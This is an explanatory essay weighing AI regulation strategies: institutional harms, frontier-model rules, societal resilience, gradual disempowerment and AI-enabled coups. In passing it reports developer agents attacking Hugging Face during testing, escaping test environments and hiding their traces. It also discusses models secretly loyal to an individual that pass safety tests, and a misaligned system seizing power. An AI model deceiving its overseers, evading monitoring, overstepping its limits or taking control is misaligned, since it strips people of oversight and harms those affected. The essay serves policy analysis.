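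The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus admires the article but thinks its argument applies only to current approaches, and in *How Generative AI is destroying society* he suggests adding "Generative" to its title. A law limited to generative AI would miss some of the worst cases, since the Dutch accusations came from predictive software. A more important challenge to the article's claim comes from a podcast conversation in which Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discussed the case for building AI tools for particular institutions instead of using general-purpose systems. If a tool built for a court can serve it without harming it, AI as such is not the cause of the damage. The article makes a good case that rushed adoption of general-purpose AI damages institutions, which is enough to justify regulation but does not establish the broader claim in its title.

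### What a test of the model misses

Before the Bletchley summit, philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, raised the question of priorities in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current products. They considered the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and called for a sociotechnical approach. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this approach considers a technical system's risks within the larger social systems it belongs to.

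A laboratory can measure how often a model invents a legal precedent, but whether an invented precedent sends somebody to prison also depends on the judge's workload, the quality of the defence and the right of appeal, which the laboratory cannot test. The same is true of larger dangers. Whether a model that can break into computers shuts down a hospital depends partly on the hospital's backups.

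The phrase "whose terms" in their title also raises a question about money and authority. A 2022 White House blueprint included limits on data use, independent audits and protection from discrimination in safety, according to Wang (2024) in *Contesting AI Safety*. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that people in the field tend to describe their goal as preventing catastrophe from future systems, although a simple definition would include any work that reduces harm from AI. A legislature that funds "AI safety" without defining it may let grant recipients choose the definition.

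### Uses behind closed doors

Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argued in October that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view, as well as products that the public can use. A rule that applies only at release gives a company a reason to keep its best model in-house, where outsiders can't see what it does.

There is some evidence of how much outsiders would miss. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton compares Anthropic's internal and public models using a chart from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Brinton calculates that the internal models were on average about 5 points ahead on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. This is one person's reading of a chart for one company. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, also worries about what it calls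 an "undisclosed-models loophole" and wants developers to disclose any system at least as capable as their best existing one, whatever its stage of development.

Amodei's principles also cover internal use, so the institutions-first and frontier-first views lead to much the same rule there. They are more likely to differ over governments, which also use AI out of public view. In testimony for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, Guariglia (2026) questioned whether the US military and intelligence agencies are meeting their obligations on transparency and civil liberties as they rush to adopt AI. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI can link scattered records to infer a person's contacts or intentions, and that developers don't yet have mature ways to test such systems for high-stakes security work. A law that applied only to frontier developers would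 not cover the agencies that buy these systems.

### Regulatory debt

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the United States has built up *regulatory debt* by relying on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws suited to new technologies and the companies that sell them. They compare this to *technical debt*, which software developers build up when they take shortcuts to meet a deadline. Each later feature then takes more work to add, until the team has to stop and rebuild the foundations.

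Privacy is their most detailed example. In 1973 a federal advisory committee proposed that there should be no secret databases, that people should be able to see and correct their records, and that data collected for one purpose should not be used for another. Congress turned these principles into the Privacy Act of 1974 but applied it only to federal agencies. It regulated companies one sector or scandal at a time. In 1988, for instance, it passed a law to protect video rental records after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history. Congress never properly regulated the web, social media and data brokers that now supply AI companies with training data, or the search engines, browsers and app stores through which those companies reach customers.

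Ramzanali and Lenhart then examine the legal and institutional basis for current frontier AI proposals. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. That authority enforces nearly a century of securities law under the supervision of a government agency, but AI has no comparable law or agency. Without them, the executive branch has improvised. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations.

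The comparison with software also supports the frontier-first side. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that some debt is reasonable when having a working product now is worth the problems it causes later, and that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary now. If most of the catastrophic risk falls in the next few years, a quick patch is the sensible choice. But they establish that the patch should not make the later repair harder. A draft bill that Anthropic privately gave to lawmakers might have made it harder, because it would have displaced state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. After the draft leaked, the company promised to rewrite parts of it.

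### The rules this view asks for

Bans are appropriate for uses of AI that no procedure could make acceptable. Hartzog and Silbey's reasoning implies that one such use is imposing prison sentences that nobody can explain, because the rule of law exists to prevent the use of force without reasons.

Where the law permits AI, people would have the right to know that software had contributed to a decision, to receive reasons specific enough to dispute, and to appeal to a person with the power to change the result. These rights cost money, partly because reviewers need time to examine each case. A reviewer who has thirty seconds per case will uphold nearly every decision, so the right to appeal will have little effect.

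Limits on government use of AI would include rules about combining records. In 1965 the Johnson administration proposed a single database of federal records, but the proposal failed after lawmakers and experts warned about privacy at hearings. According to Hartzog and Silbey, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body in Trump's second administration, used AI to combine federal data that agencies had deliberately kept apart. The Privacy Act was already in force, which suggests that how well a limit works depends on the people who enforce it.

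Competition and data law would regulate the companies that control what AI depends on, including cloud computing, personal data and app stores. Ramzanali and Lenhart would have a new expert agency enforce these laws, along with safety testing and transparency requirements. The agency would therefore do much of what advocates of constraining frontier models first want, but as part of a wider job. It would still have to decide each year how to divide its engineers between frontier models and its other work.

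The treaty closest to this programme is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign, but signing does not bind them until they ratify the treaty.

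Parties to the convention must take measures to stop AI from being used to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. They must ensure that people whose rights an AI system significantly affects can get enough information to contest its decisions and can complain to a competent authority. They must also assess risks throughout a system's life and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. The convention sets no threshold for computing power or capability, so it can cover a simple benefits algorithm as well as a frontier model.

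The convention is much weaker than this list suggests. Each country chooses its own measures and has considerable freedom in how it deals with private companies that aren't acting for the state. The convention excludes national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, so it would not cover many of the government uses that worry Guariglia. Countries report to a conference of the parties, which cannot fine them.

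### Is "institutions" too broad a target for a statute?

The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that law regulate an "AI system", which it defines to include the learning software, the institutional setting in which people use it and the public policy built into it. This gives lawmakers a narrower target than "institutions", which a sceptical legislator could call too broad to protect by law because the word covers everything from courts to newspapers.

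People build policy into software when they decide which errors to tolerate. Suppose a benefits office screens 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. At one setting, the software flags 900 of the fraudulent claims (90%) and 4,950 of the honest ones (5%), so about 85% of the people it flags are honest. A more cautious setting flags 600 fraudulent claims (60%) and 990 honest ones (1%). It misses 300 more frauds but spares 3,960 honest people an investigation.

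A statute can deal with this choice without defining an institution. It could require the office to publish both error rates, cap the error rate for honest claimants, and bar the office from stopping a payment until an official has checked the claim. The Knight Institute's essay puts policy questions like these ahead of questions about individual rights. This example supports that order because a limit on errors protects everyone the office screens, including people who would not use a right of appeal, though a sensible law would include both.

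A law that lists particular uses could instead become as narrow as the one on video rentals. Letting an agency add uses to the list would help. The law still couldn't prevent some of the harms Hartzog and Silbey fear, because no statute can make colleagues learn from one another or readers trust a newspaper, and rules about the press could let officials control speech. Funding courts, schools and newsrooms might do more about those harms than any rule about AI.

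## The case for making society more resilient instead

A hospital that keeps offline copies of its patient records can recover from a ransomware attack, whether a person or an AI agent carried it out. Supporters of resilience want laws and public money to spread this kind of protection because they doubt governments can keep dangerous AI away from every attacker. Some oppose most restrictions on frontier models, while others want those restrictions too.

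### What "normal technology" means

The best-known advocates of resilience are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI is a tool people can control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't mean minor. They expect AI's largest effects on the economy to take decades because, although a laboratory may improve a model within months, somebody then has to turn it into a product, and a hospital that buys it has to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators.

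Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's *capability*, which is what it can do, from its *power*, which is its ability to change the world. A model may be able to plan a $10 million transfer out of a company's account, but it still needs a login and a bank that accepts the instruction. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that many limits on a system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. If the bank requires two employees to approve every large transfer, the rule applies however capable the model becomes. But capability still matters, because a model that can deceive both employees could get the transfer approved.

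Narayanan and Kapoor think most defences belong downstream, close to the possible harm. A request for a model to draft a payment reminder can look the same whether it comes from a supplier or a thief, but the recipient's mail filter can check where the message came from. In *at a glance*, a list of their essays, they compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

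Resilience in this sense includes some institutions-first measures. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists protecting democratic institutions and civil society as one of four kinds of resilience. According to a review in Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose aggressive safety legislation such as California's vetoed SB 1047, but their argument does not apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

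### Why restrictions on models could be fragile

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary laws, including bans on selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They object mainly to *nonproliferation*, the attempt to stop a dangerous technology from spreading. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, and even that took decades of diplomacy. AI has no such physical bottleneck. Its methods are well known, and *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones.

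A defence that relies on a few companies guarding their models can also fail all at once. Suppose ten companies each hold a dangerous model, and each has a 2% chance per year of having it stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one within five years is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A discovery that made training much cheaper could also let others build such a model without stealing one. Defences spread across banks, hospitals and DNA suppliers are less likely to fail together, unless those organisations all use the same vulnerable software.

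Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is cybersecurity. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, developers improved their software and paid people to report flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws far faster than unaided people have been free for years. Defenders, who have better access to their own systems than attackers do, came to use these tools routinely. The American government did try to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. If those restrictions had lasted, they would have held back an important defence.

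They do not reject every restriction. They call export controls on chips modest, and accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses the normal process of government. Congress would have to debate and pass the law Amodei proposes, so by the last test it is less extraordinary than the export-control order the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June.

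Narayanan and Kapoor's case on misuse does not depend on slow adoption, since criminals can use a new model without the organisational changes a business would need. Slow adoption makes society harder to defend. Schools and small hospitals need better defences, but by the pair's own theory such organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. Attackers could be using a new model years before these organisations do.

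### What they changed after the Hugging Face attack

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, but the July attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation. In September 2026 they responded in their newsletter with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, admitting that they had paid too little attention to the dangers of development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity.

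They think the incidents support another part of their theory, that warning signs appear before serious harm. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence includes only incidents that people noticed.

Their policy position has moved towards the frontier-first view. In May they counted it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. In September they said those companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. They also wanted standards for how the companies organise their safety work, which they called a key way to "pace the frontier". Liability fits their May essay well enough, because a company that runs an agent is directly responsible for it. But standards that slow a company down before anything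 has gone wrong are closer to the precautionary rules they had warned about.

They also want more spending on *AI control*, which means safeguards outside the model, such as cutting off an agent's internet access. They expect an extra dollar spent on control to do more good than one spent on alignment. But neither would stop a criminal who deliberately uses a model for an attack, so they still consider downstream defences urgent.

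### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues give a method for choosing such defences in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They assume that an AI capability exists and has spread, and ask how society could reduce the harm. They compare this to adapting to climate change rather than cutting emissions. People can avoid the harmful use, defend against it when it happens, or remedy the damage afterwards.

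One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends messages tailored to particular employees to get into a company's systems. Here the target is an arms manufacturer, and the criminal plans to sell its designs to a foreign state. The company could make the harmful use harder by hiding its employees' contact details. Criminal penalties also belong at this stage, because they discourage people from trying. To defend itself, the company could train staff and install software that warns them of suspicious messages. As a remedy, it could keep false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer can't trust what the criminal sells.

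The gains from these measures multiply. Suppose criminals send 100,000 messages to many such companies, 1% of the messages lead to a break-in, and each break-in costs $50,000. Hiding contact details halves the number of messages, training and filters cut the success rate to 0.2%, and false documents halve the cost of each break-in:

| Measures in place | Messages | Break-ins | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
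| None | 100,000 | 1,000 | $50 million |
| Avoid | 50,000 | 500 | $25 million |
| Avoid and defend | 50,000 | 100 | $5 million |
| Avoid, defend and remedy | 50,000 | 100 | $2.5 million |

Together the measures reduce the loss by 95%. But if AI lets criminals send forty times as many messages, the loss rises to $100 million, twice what it was before anyone adapted. The companies would then need defences that don't weaken as the number of messages grows. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that very few staff should have access to the most sensitive files, and only with colleagues' approval. AI could also help with the filtering. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) describes models that learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it.

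The same method can protect institutions. Remedies for a manipulated election include an impartial investigation and, in extreme cases, a new vote. Governments could keep people in charge of important decisions by limiting automation in high-stakes roles until the systems prove trustworthy, and by requiring human approval after that. Supporters of the institutions-first view ask for similar rules.

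Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation becomes more important as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As smaller developers become able to train such models, governments will find it harder to oversee every developer. Bernardi and colleagues still present adaptation as a complement to rules on models, and their senior author, Markus Anderljung, also led the 2023 proposal for frontier regulation. They want developers to test models before release, share what they find, and release models in stages, because defenders need information and time.

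### When the danger is not in the model

Another reason to look beyond models is that their abilities can grow after developers finish testing them. *Position*, a June 2026 paper by Goemans, Altman and colleagues, calls these improvements "non-model gains" and describes three main types.

*Inference gain* comes from having a model work longer on each answer, as o1 does. A new technique of this kind let Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. *Systems gain* comes from tools and from *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it work through a long task or coordinate several copies of itself. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's coding tool for a spying campaign. *Asset gain* comes from combining a model with something its developer never had, such as secret data on pathogens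 or undisclosed software flaws. Specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would, but the effect of such assets is hard to estimate because access to them is restricted.

Suppose a regulator tests a model in March, finds that it can't break into a practice network, and approves it. In June somebody publishes a scaffold that lets the same model succeed, and anyone can easily copy it. The March result was accurate at the time, but it now understates the danger. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers assess what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, and that developers keep testing after release. They doubt that any developer can anticipate everything users will build.

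This weakens rules that rely on a single test before release, but does not make them pointless. Goemans and colleagues accept that the underlying model still limits what scaffolding can achieve, and that many of the most impressive demonstrations used frontier or near-frontier models. They would add duties for companies that build much more capable systems on top of a model, supervision of whole organisations, and rules for how AI agents interact. Each addition has gaps. Supervising organisations does little about open-weight models, and monitoring cloud computing raises privacy problems. Resilience is meant to deal with harm that gets past all these measures or occurs before they are ready.

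Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if regulators paid less attention to its models. But the paper proposes keeping rules for developers, and some of its additions would also apply to Google.

### Is existing law enough?

A related view is that AI needs few new laws because each sector already has its own. A lender that discriminates by race breaks the law whether a clerk or a program made the decision, and bank examiners know far more about lending than a new AI agency would. Under this approach, legislators would not have to define a frontier model. Goemans and colleagues give this view some support, noting that companies building products on AI models often already have duties under product liability, data protection, consumer protection or sector-specific law.

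In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), Ben Lorica, who writes the technology newsletter Gradient Flow, relies on existing sector law by default. He thinks an AI catastrophe is relatively unlikely and is cautious about new regulation. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written after the Hugging Face attack, takes a similar view. Its two writers claim no special knowledge of AI, but draw on careers spent studying environmental risks. They argue that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that workable remedies are less sweeping than either side assumes.

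But Lorica makes exceptions. He would support security requirements for the systems on which laboratories train models, reports of serious incidents involving internal models, and access to those models for independent evaluators. He also considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise. These measures all concern what happens inside a laboratory, where no sector regulator has a reason to be involved. He also thinks it can be hard to tell, after deployment, whether the developer or the company using the model caused the harm. Sector law works best when a regulated business harms an identifiable customer, as happens in many institutional harms but few frontier ones.

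### Harm that arrives before the defences

Both approaches could fail if harm spreads faster than people can respond. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, writes that a task that required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She calls such intervals "adaptation buffers" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* and wants society to use them to build defences.

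Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose a frontier developer reports that its new model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and open-weight models can do the same six months later. If hospitals need 18 months to replace the software, they will be exposed for 12 months. A law that delayed the spread of this ability by three months would reduce the exposure to nine months. Public funding that halved the replacement time would reduce it to three, and the two measures together would eliminate it.

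Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have much less time to adapt. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is enough. If these critics are right, many defences will arrive too late, but building them would be no less urgent. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also rejects the view that AI is normal technology, yet accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing down would be too risky for defenders while their adversaries improve.

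Supporters of resilience can reply that much of the work doesn't have to wait for a warning. Backup power keeps a hospital running whatever caused the blackout, and a health regulator could require it under existing law. Developers could also give defenders early access to a new model so they can repair flaws before attackers find them. This reply is weaker when a developer's own agents attack someone during testing, as happened to Hugging Face, because the target has no warning and only the developer can prevent the attack at its source.

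Resilience also requires a capable government. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it needs Congress to pass laws and provide money, and agencies to cooperate, none of which the United States does well. A frontier regulator might have ten companies to visit, while a resilience programme would have to reach thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies. Narayanan and Kapoor still prefer resilience, partly because the same skills will be useful for every later technology. That is a good reason to start, but it doesn't shorten the 18 months in the hospital example.

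The most difficult cases are harms that nobody can undo. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than society can solve them, and that some of the damage could be permanent. No remedy would bring back the victims of an engineered pathogen, so the defences have to be ready beforehand. Companies that make DNA to order can already screen for dangerous sequences, and Goemans and colleagues note that the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen. A private buyer could still look for one that doesn't. Until every supplier screens, keeping the most dangerous biological abilities out of widely available models would give people protection that the present defences can't.

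## The case that the two aims cannot be separated

People who refuse to rank the two aims make several claims that are easily confused. Some say that if advocates of regulation fight each other, opponents of all regulation will win. Others say that the decay of institutions could itself lead to catastrophe. Some also warn that a small group could use frontier models to seize control of a state. A lawmaker could accept any one of these claims and reject the others, because they rest on different evidence.

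### Divided advocates

Law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that regulation is unlikely to gain political momentum while its supporters can't agree on why AI is dangerous. They think concern about catastrophe and concern about present harms help each other. Fear of catastrophe attracts attention and money, and may win over people who care little about privacy or discrimination. Laws against present harms give legislatures something to amend when a new danger appears.

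Some opponents already treat the two camps as one. Arnold and Toner mention a venture capitalist's manifesto that lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" under the heading "The Enemy".

Suppose a bill needs 60 votes out of 100. Forty members would vote for a law constraining frontier models and 35 for a law protecting institutions, including 10 who would vote for either. Neither law would pass alone. But 40 + 35 − 10 = 65 members want at least one of them, so a combined bill could pass if those who wanted only one half accepted the other. It would fail if six or more of them disliked the other half more than they liked their own.

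Some probably would. Arnold and Toner note that worries about labour and race appeal to the left, while many people who fear catastrophe are closer to technology libertarians or national security hawks. But neither essay identifies a bill that failed because its supporters were divided. Surveys can show whether worrying about one harm makes people worry less about the other, but not how legislators would vote on a combined bill.

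### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reason

Maas and Stix (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, suggested that the camps borrow an idea from constitutional law, the *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people agree on a rule but not on the principle behind it. For example, one legislator might want AI companies to keep records of their models' failures so that investigators can spot an attempt to make a pathogen. Another might want the same records so that a rejected job applicant can sue. They can pass the law without settling whose reason is better.

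Such agreements have some basis. According to Bristow and colleagues, both camps support many of the same policies and think technology companies usually fail to take ethics and responsibility seriously. Both also seem to fear that flaws built into AI today will be harder to remove later.

The difficulty comes when an agency has to apply the rule. If the law covers "serious" failures, the agency must decide whether that includes an agent that escaped a test environment and harmed nobody, or a hiring tool that wrongly rejected 400 people. It can include both on paper, but an agency that can afford only one team of inspectors needs a reason to prefer one kind of failure, and the legislators deliberately left that reason out. Incompletely theorised agreements therefore work best for rules that are cheap to enforce in full.

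### Harm that builds up

The claim about decaying institutions would matter even if every advocate cooperated. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The risk is *decisive* if an abrupt, large-scale event would do this, and *accumulative* if smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

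Her example is set in 2040. Fake recordings have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into networks through household devices, and surveillance has become routine. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and recovery is hard to organise because people have learned to distrust everything they see. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

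Moderate damage to several safeguards could greatly raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a society recovers from a blackout unless five safeguards all fail, such as backup power, working banks and a broadcaster that people believe. If each fails independently one time in ten, all five fail in 1 blackout out of 100,000 (0.1^5). If AI weakens each safeguard until it fails half the time, the figure rises to about 3% (0.5^5), more than 3,000 times as high. Real safeguards tend to fail together, so the starting risk would be higher and the increase smaller. Even so, none of the five changes would look like a step towards catastrophe on its own.

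The scenario requires the disruptions to reinforce each other faster than people can respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh uses only feedback that makes matters worse, and finds it implausible that a society would slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair, since she allows for temporary recoveries and mentions citizens who resist surveillance. But in her account, governments respond to them with more surveillance, so resistance never improves anything. Jedlička still expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

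The collapse also has to be permanent. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local problem can quickly become global, but not that a collapse would be permanent, because economies reopened.

Kasirzadeh's theory needs only a modest disturbance as the trigger, but her example is a simultaneous attack on three continents, which is the kind of event a frontier law is meant to prevent. Lawmakers could interrupt the chain of events by stopping the attack or by keeping society strong enough to withstand it, so the scenario connects the two aims without proving that a legislature must pursue both. The best reason to protect institutions as well is that they would also help against a trigger nobody had foreseen.

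Kasirzadeh herself proposes different remedies for the two risks. For decisive risk, she wants central control of advanced AI development, similar to nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risk, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. She would join these remedies in a single framework, though both would still need funding. The EU AI Act already puts rules for models and rules for uses in one law.

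### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to catastrophe, in which no AI system has to disobey anyone. Its premise is that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or going on strike, and partly because institutions can't run without people. A government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its decisions, and soldiers, who could refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more than elections to keep governments responsive.

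Their evidence includes *rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. With little need to tax their citizens, these governments can ignore most of them and buy the loyalty of elites and the army. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions may survive a windfall. Norway still needs people to run its courts and army, however, and AI could remove that need too.

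The next step is that AI replaces people in nearly all these roles. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to labour, because machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could compete with people across almost all thinking work, including the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. This might not happen, or it might take decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A legislature could also slow it by reserving some decisions for people.

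If AI replaces people, they lose influence. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from taxes on wages. A tax strike by half the workers would cost it $35 billion. If taxes on AI companies' profits later provide most of the revenue and taxes on wages only $10 billion, the same strike would cost $5 billion. But retired people do little paid work and still have considerable influence in democracies because they vote. So formal rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while other people count the votes and enforce the result.

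Kulveit and colleagues add that AI would act on existing bad incentives more effectively. A company that profits from compulsive use of its product could use AI to test thousands of ways to encourage that use. This is the easiest part of the argument to accept, since recommendation software already does something similar, but it is also where ordinary consumer law could help most.

Normally one institution can correct another. For instance, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depended on their taxes. Companies enriched by automation could also lobby against any correction. Jedlička's objection applies here too, because people who lose their jobs are likely to organise. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI surveillance could let a state stop protests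 before they grow. But a democracy would first have to build that surveillance, and voters and courts would have a chance to prevent it.

The last step in the argument is that the loss becomes permanent. This is most convincing if police and armies no longer need people, because mass refusal and revolt would then stop working. If they still need people, a population that had lost its economic power might win it back.

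Someone who gave each of these six steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would put the whole sequence at about 26% (0.8^6). That is too low for a confident prediction but extremely high for the risk of a permanent catastrophe. The percentages are illustrative, and the result would be much lower if even one step were unlikely.

A law that makes individual models safe would not solve this problem, because every system could be doing what its user wanted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Much of the work would have to happen downstream, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their basic needs. The same competition that worries frontier-first advocates would make this difficult, because a country that kept people in its offices and army might fall behind one that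 replaced them with AI.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They would start by measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. Those statistics would be worth collecting, but legislators who had them would still be far from writing a bill that could stop a government from becoming independent of its citizens.

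### How a small group could seize a state

Anyone who wants to overthrow an elected government needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to obey the new rulers, and the attempt will fail if enough of them refuse. *AI-enabled coups*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes how advanced AI could remove the need for their cooperation.

A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. Someone at an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and the model could pass its safety tests and be deployed by the military before anyone noticed. A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable models to themselves, then use them to plan, persuade, break into computers or design weapons until nobody could stop them.

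Rules for developers can't block the first of these routes, because a president could pressure the developer or have the government build its own system. Constitutional rules would have to require military AI to obey the law instead of an individual, and let legislators and courts check that it does. Those rules would do little about a secret loyalty, because nobody would know they had been broken. Someone would have to audit the model's training and protect it from tampering. Exclusive access calls for both approaches. Developers could share their models with several independent bodies, and governments could buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

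The two kinds of rule can also conflict. Protecting a model's weights from theft means giving fewer people access to them, while preventing exclusive access means letting more people use the model or see how others use it. A law could ease the conflict by giving inspectors from the legislature access to the developer's computers and usage records without letting them copy the model.

A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* connects the danger of a coup to loss of control. The plotters would have to trust AI to take power for them and couldn't easily use people to check it, so a misaligned system would have an unusually good opportunity to take power for itself. The comment gives no evidence for this reasoning, and the danger of a coup remains hypothetical because armies still need soldiers. Its urgency depends partly on how fast armies automate. But audits should begin early, because a model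 could acquire a secret loyalty long before an army uses it. The possibility of a coup makes a better case for joint legislation than slow institutional decay does, because developer rules and constitutional rules could each block a route to a coup that the other leaves open.

### Measures that serve both aims

Several measures would be useful whichever harm a legislator feared most:

| Measure | Use against frontier risks | Use in protecting institutions |
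|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals agents that escape tests | Reveals repeated errors in public decisions |
| Whistleblower protection | Lets laboratory staff report ignored dangers | Lets officials report unlawful surveillance |
| Independent audit | Checks for dangerous abilities and hidden loyalties | Checks error rates and discrimination |
| Limits on secret government use | Make an AI-enabled coup harder | Let legislators and courts enforce rights |
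| Technical staff in government | Test developers' safety claims | Test software before an agency buys it |
| Clear liability | Encourages careful development | Helps injured people get compensation |

Arnold and Toner want a public system for tracking AI incidents, with government funding and powers to investigate, like those in aviation. Federal agencies could create demand for auditors by requiring independent certification of at least some of the AI they buy. A public board could then supervise the auditors, as one already supervises the firms that audit American public companies.

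Much of this work remains to be done. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had relatively stable arrangements in areas such as reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and many of the report's contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes. The report excludes military AI, so it does not cover the government uses most relevant to a coup.

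Even shared measures may need different people or powers for each aim. Tokson and colleagues give the example of *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. One exercise can look for both abusive answers and dangerous information. But it takes a biologist to judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen, and a lawyer with the claimant's file to judge whether a benefits decision was lawful. Whistleblowers also need different protection. A laboratory employee may have signed a confidentiality agreement, whereas an official who objects to a classified programme needs a lawful way to tell someone with security clearance.

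### What lawmakers would still have to rank

Other measures mainly serve one of the two aims. Better protection of model weights, or a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one, would do almost nothing for a person wrongly accused of benefit fraud. A right to appeal to a human official, a limit on false fraud accusations, or a ban on faked recordings of candidates would do little to stop an agent from attacking a power grid.

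A supporter of the joint view could rightly point out that benefit appeals help indirectly, for instance by keeping trained officials in government who might refuse to cooperate with a coup. But a legislator worried mainly about coups would have much better places to start.

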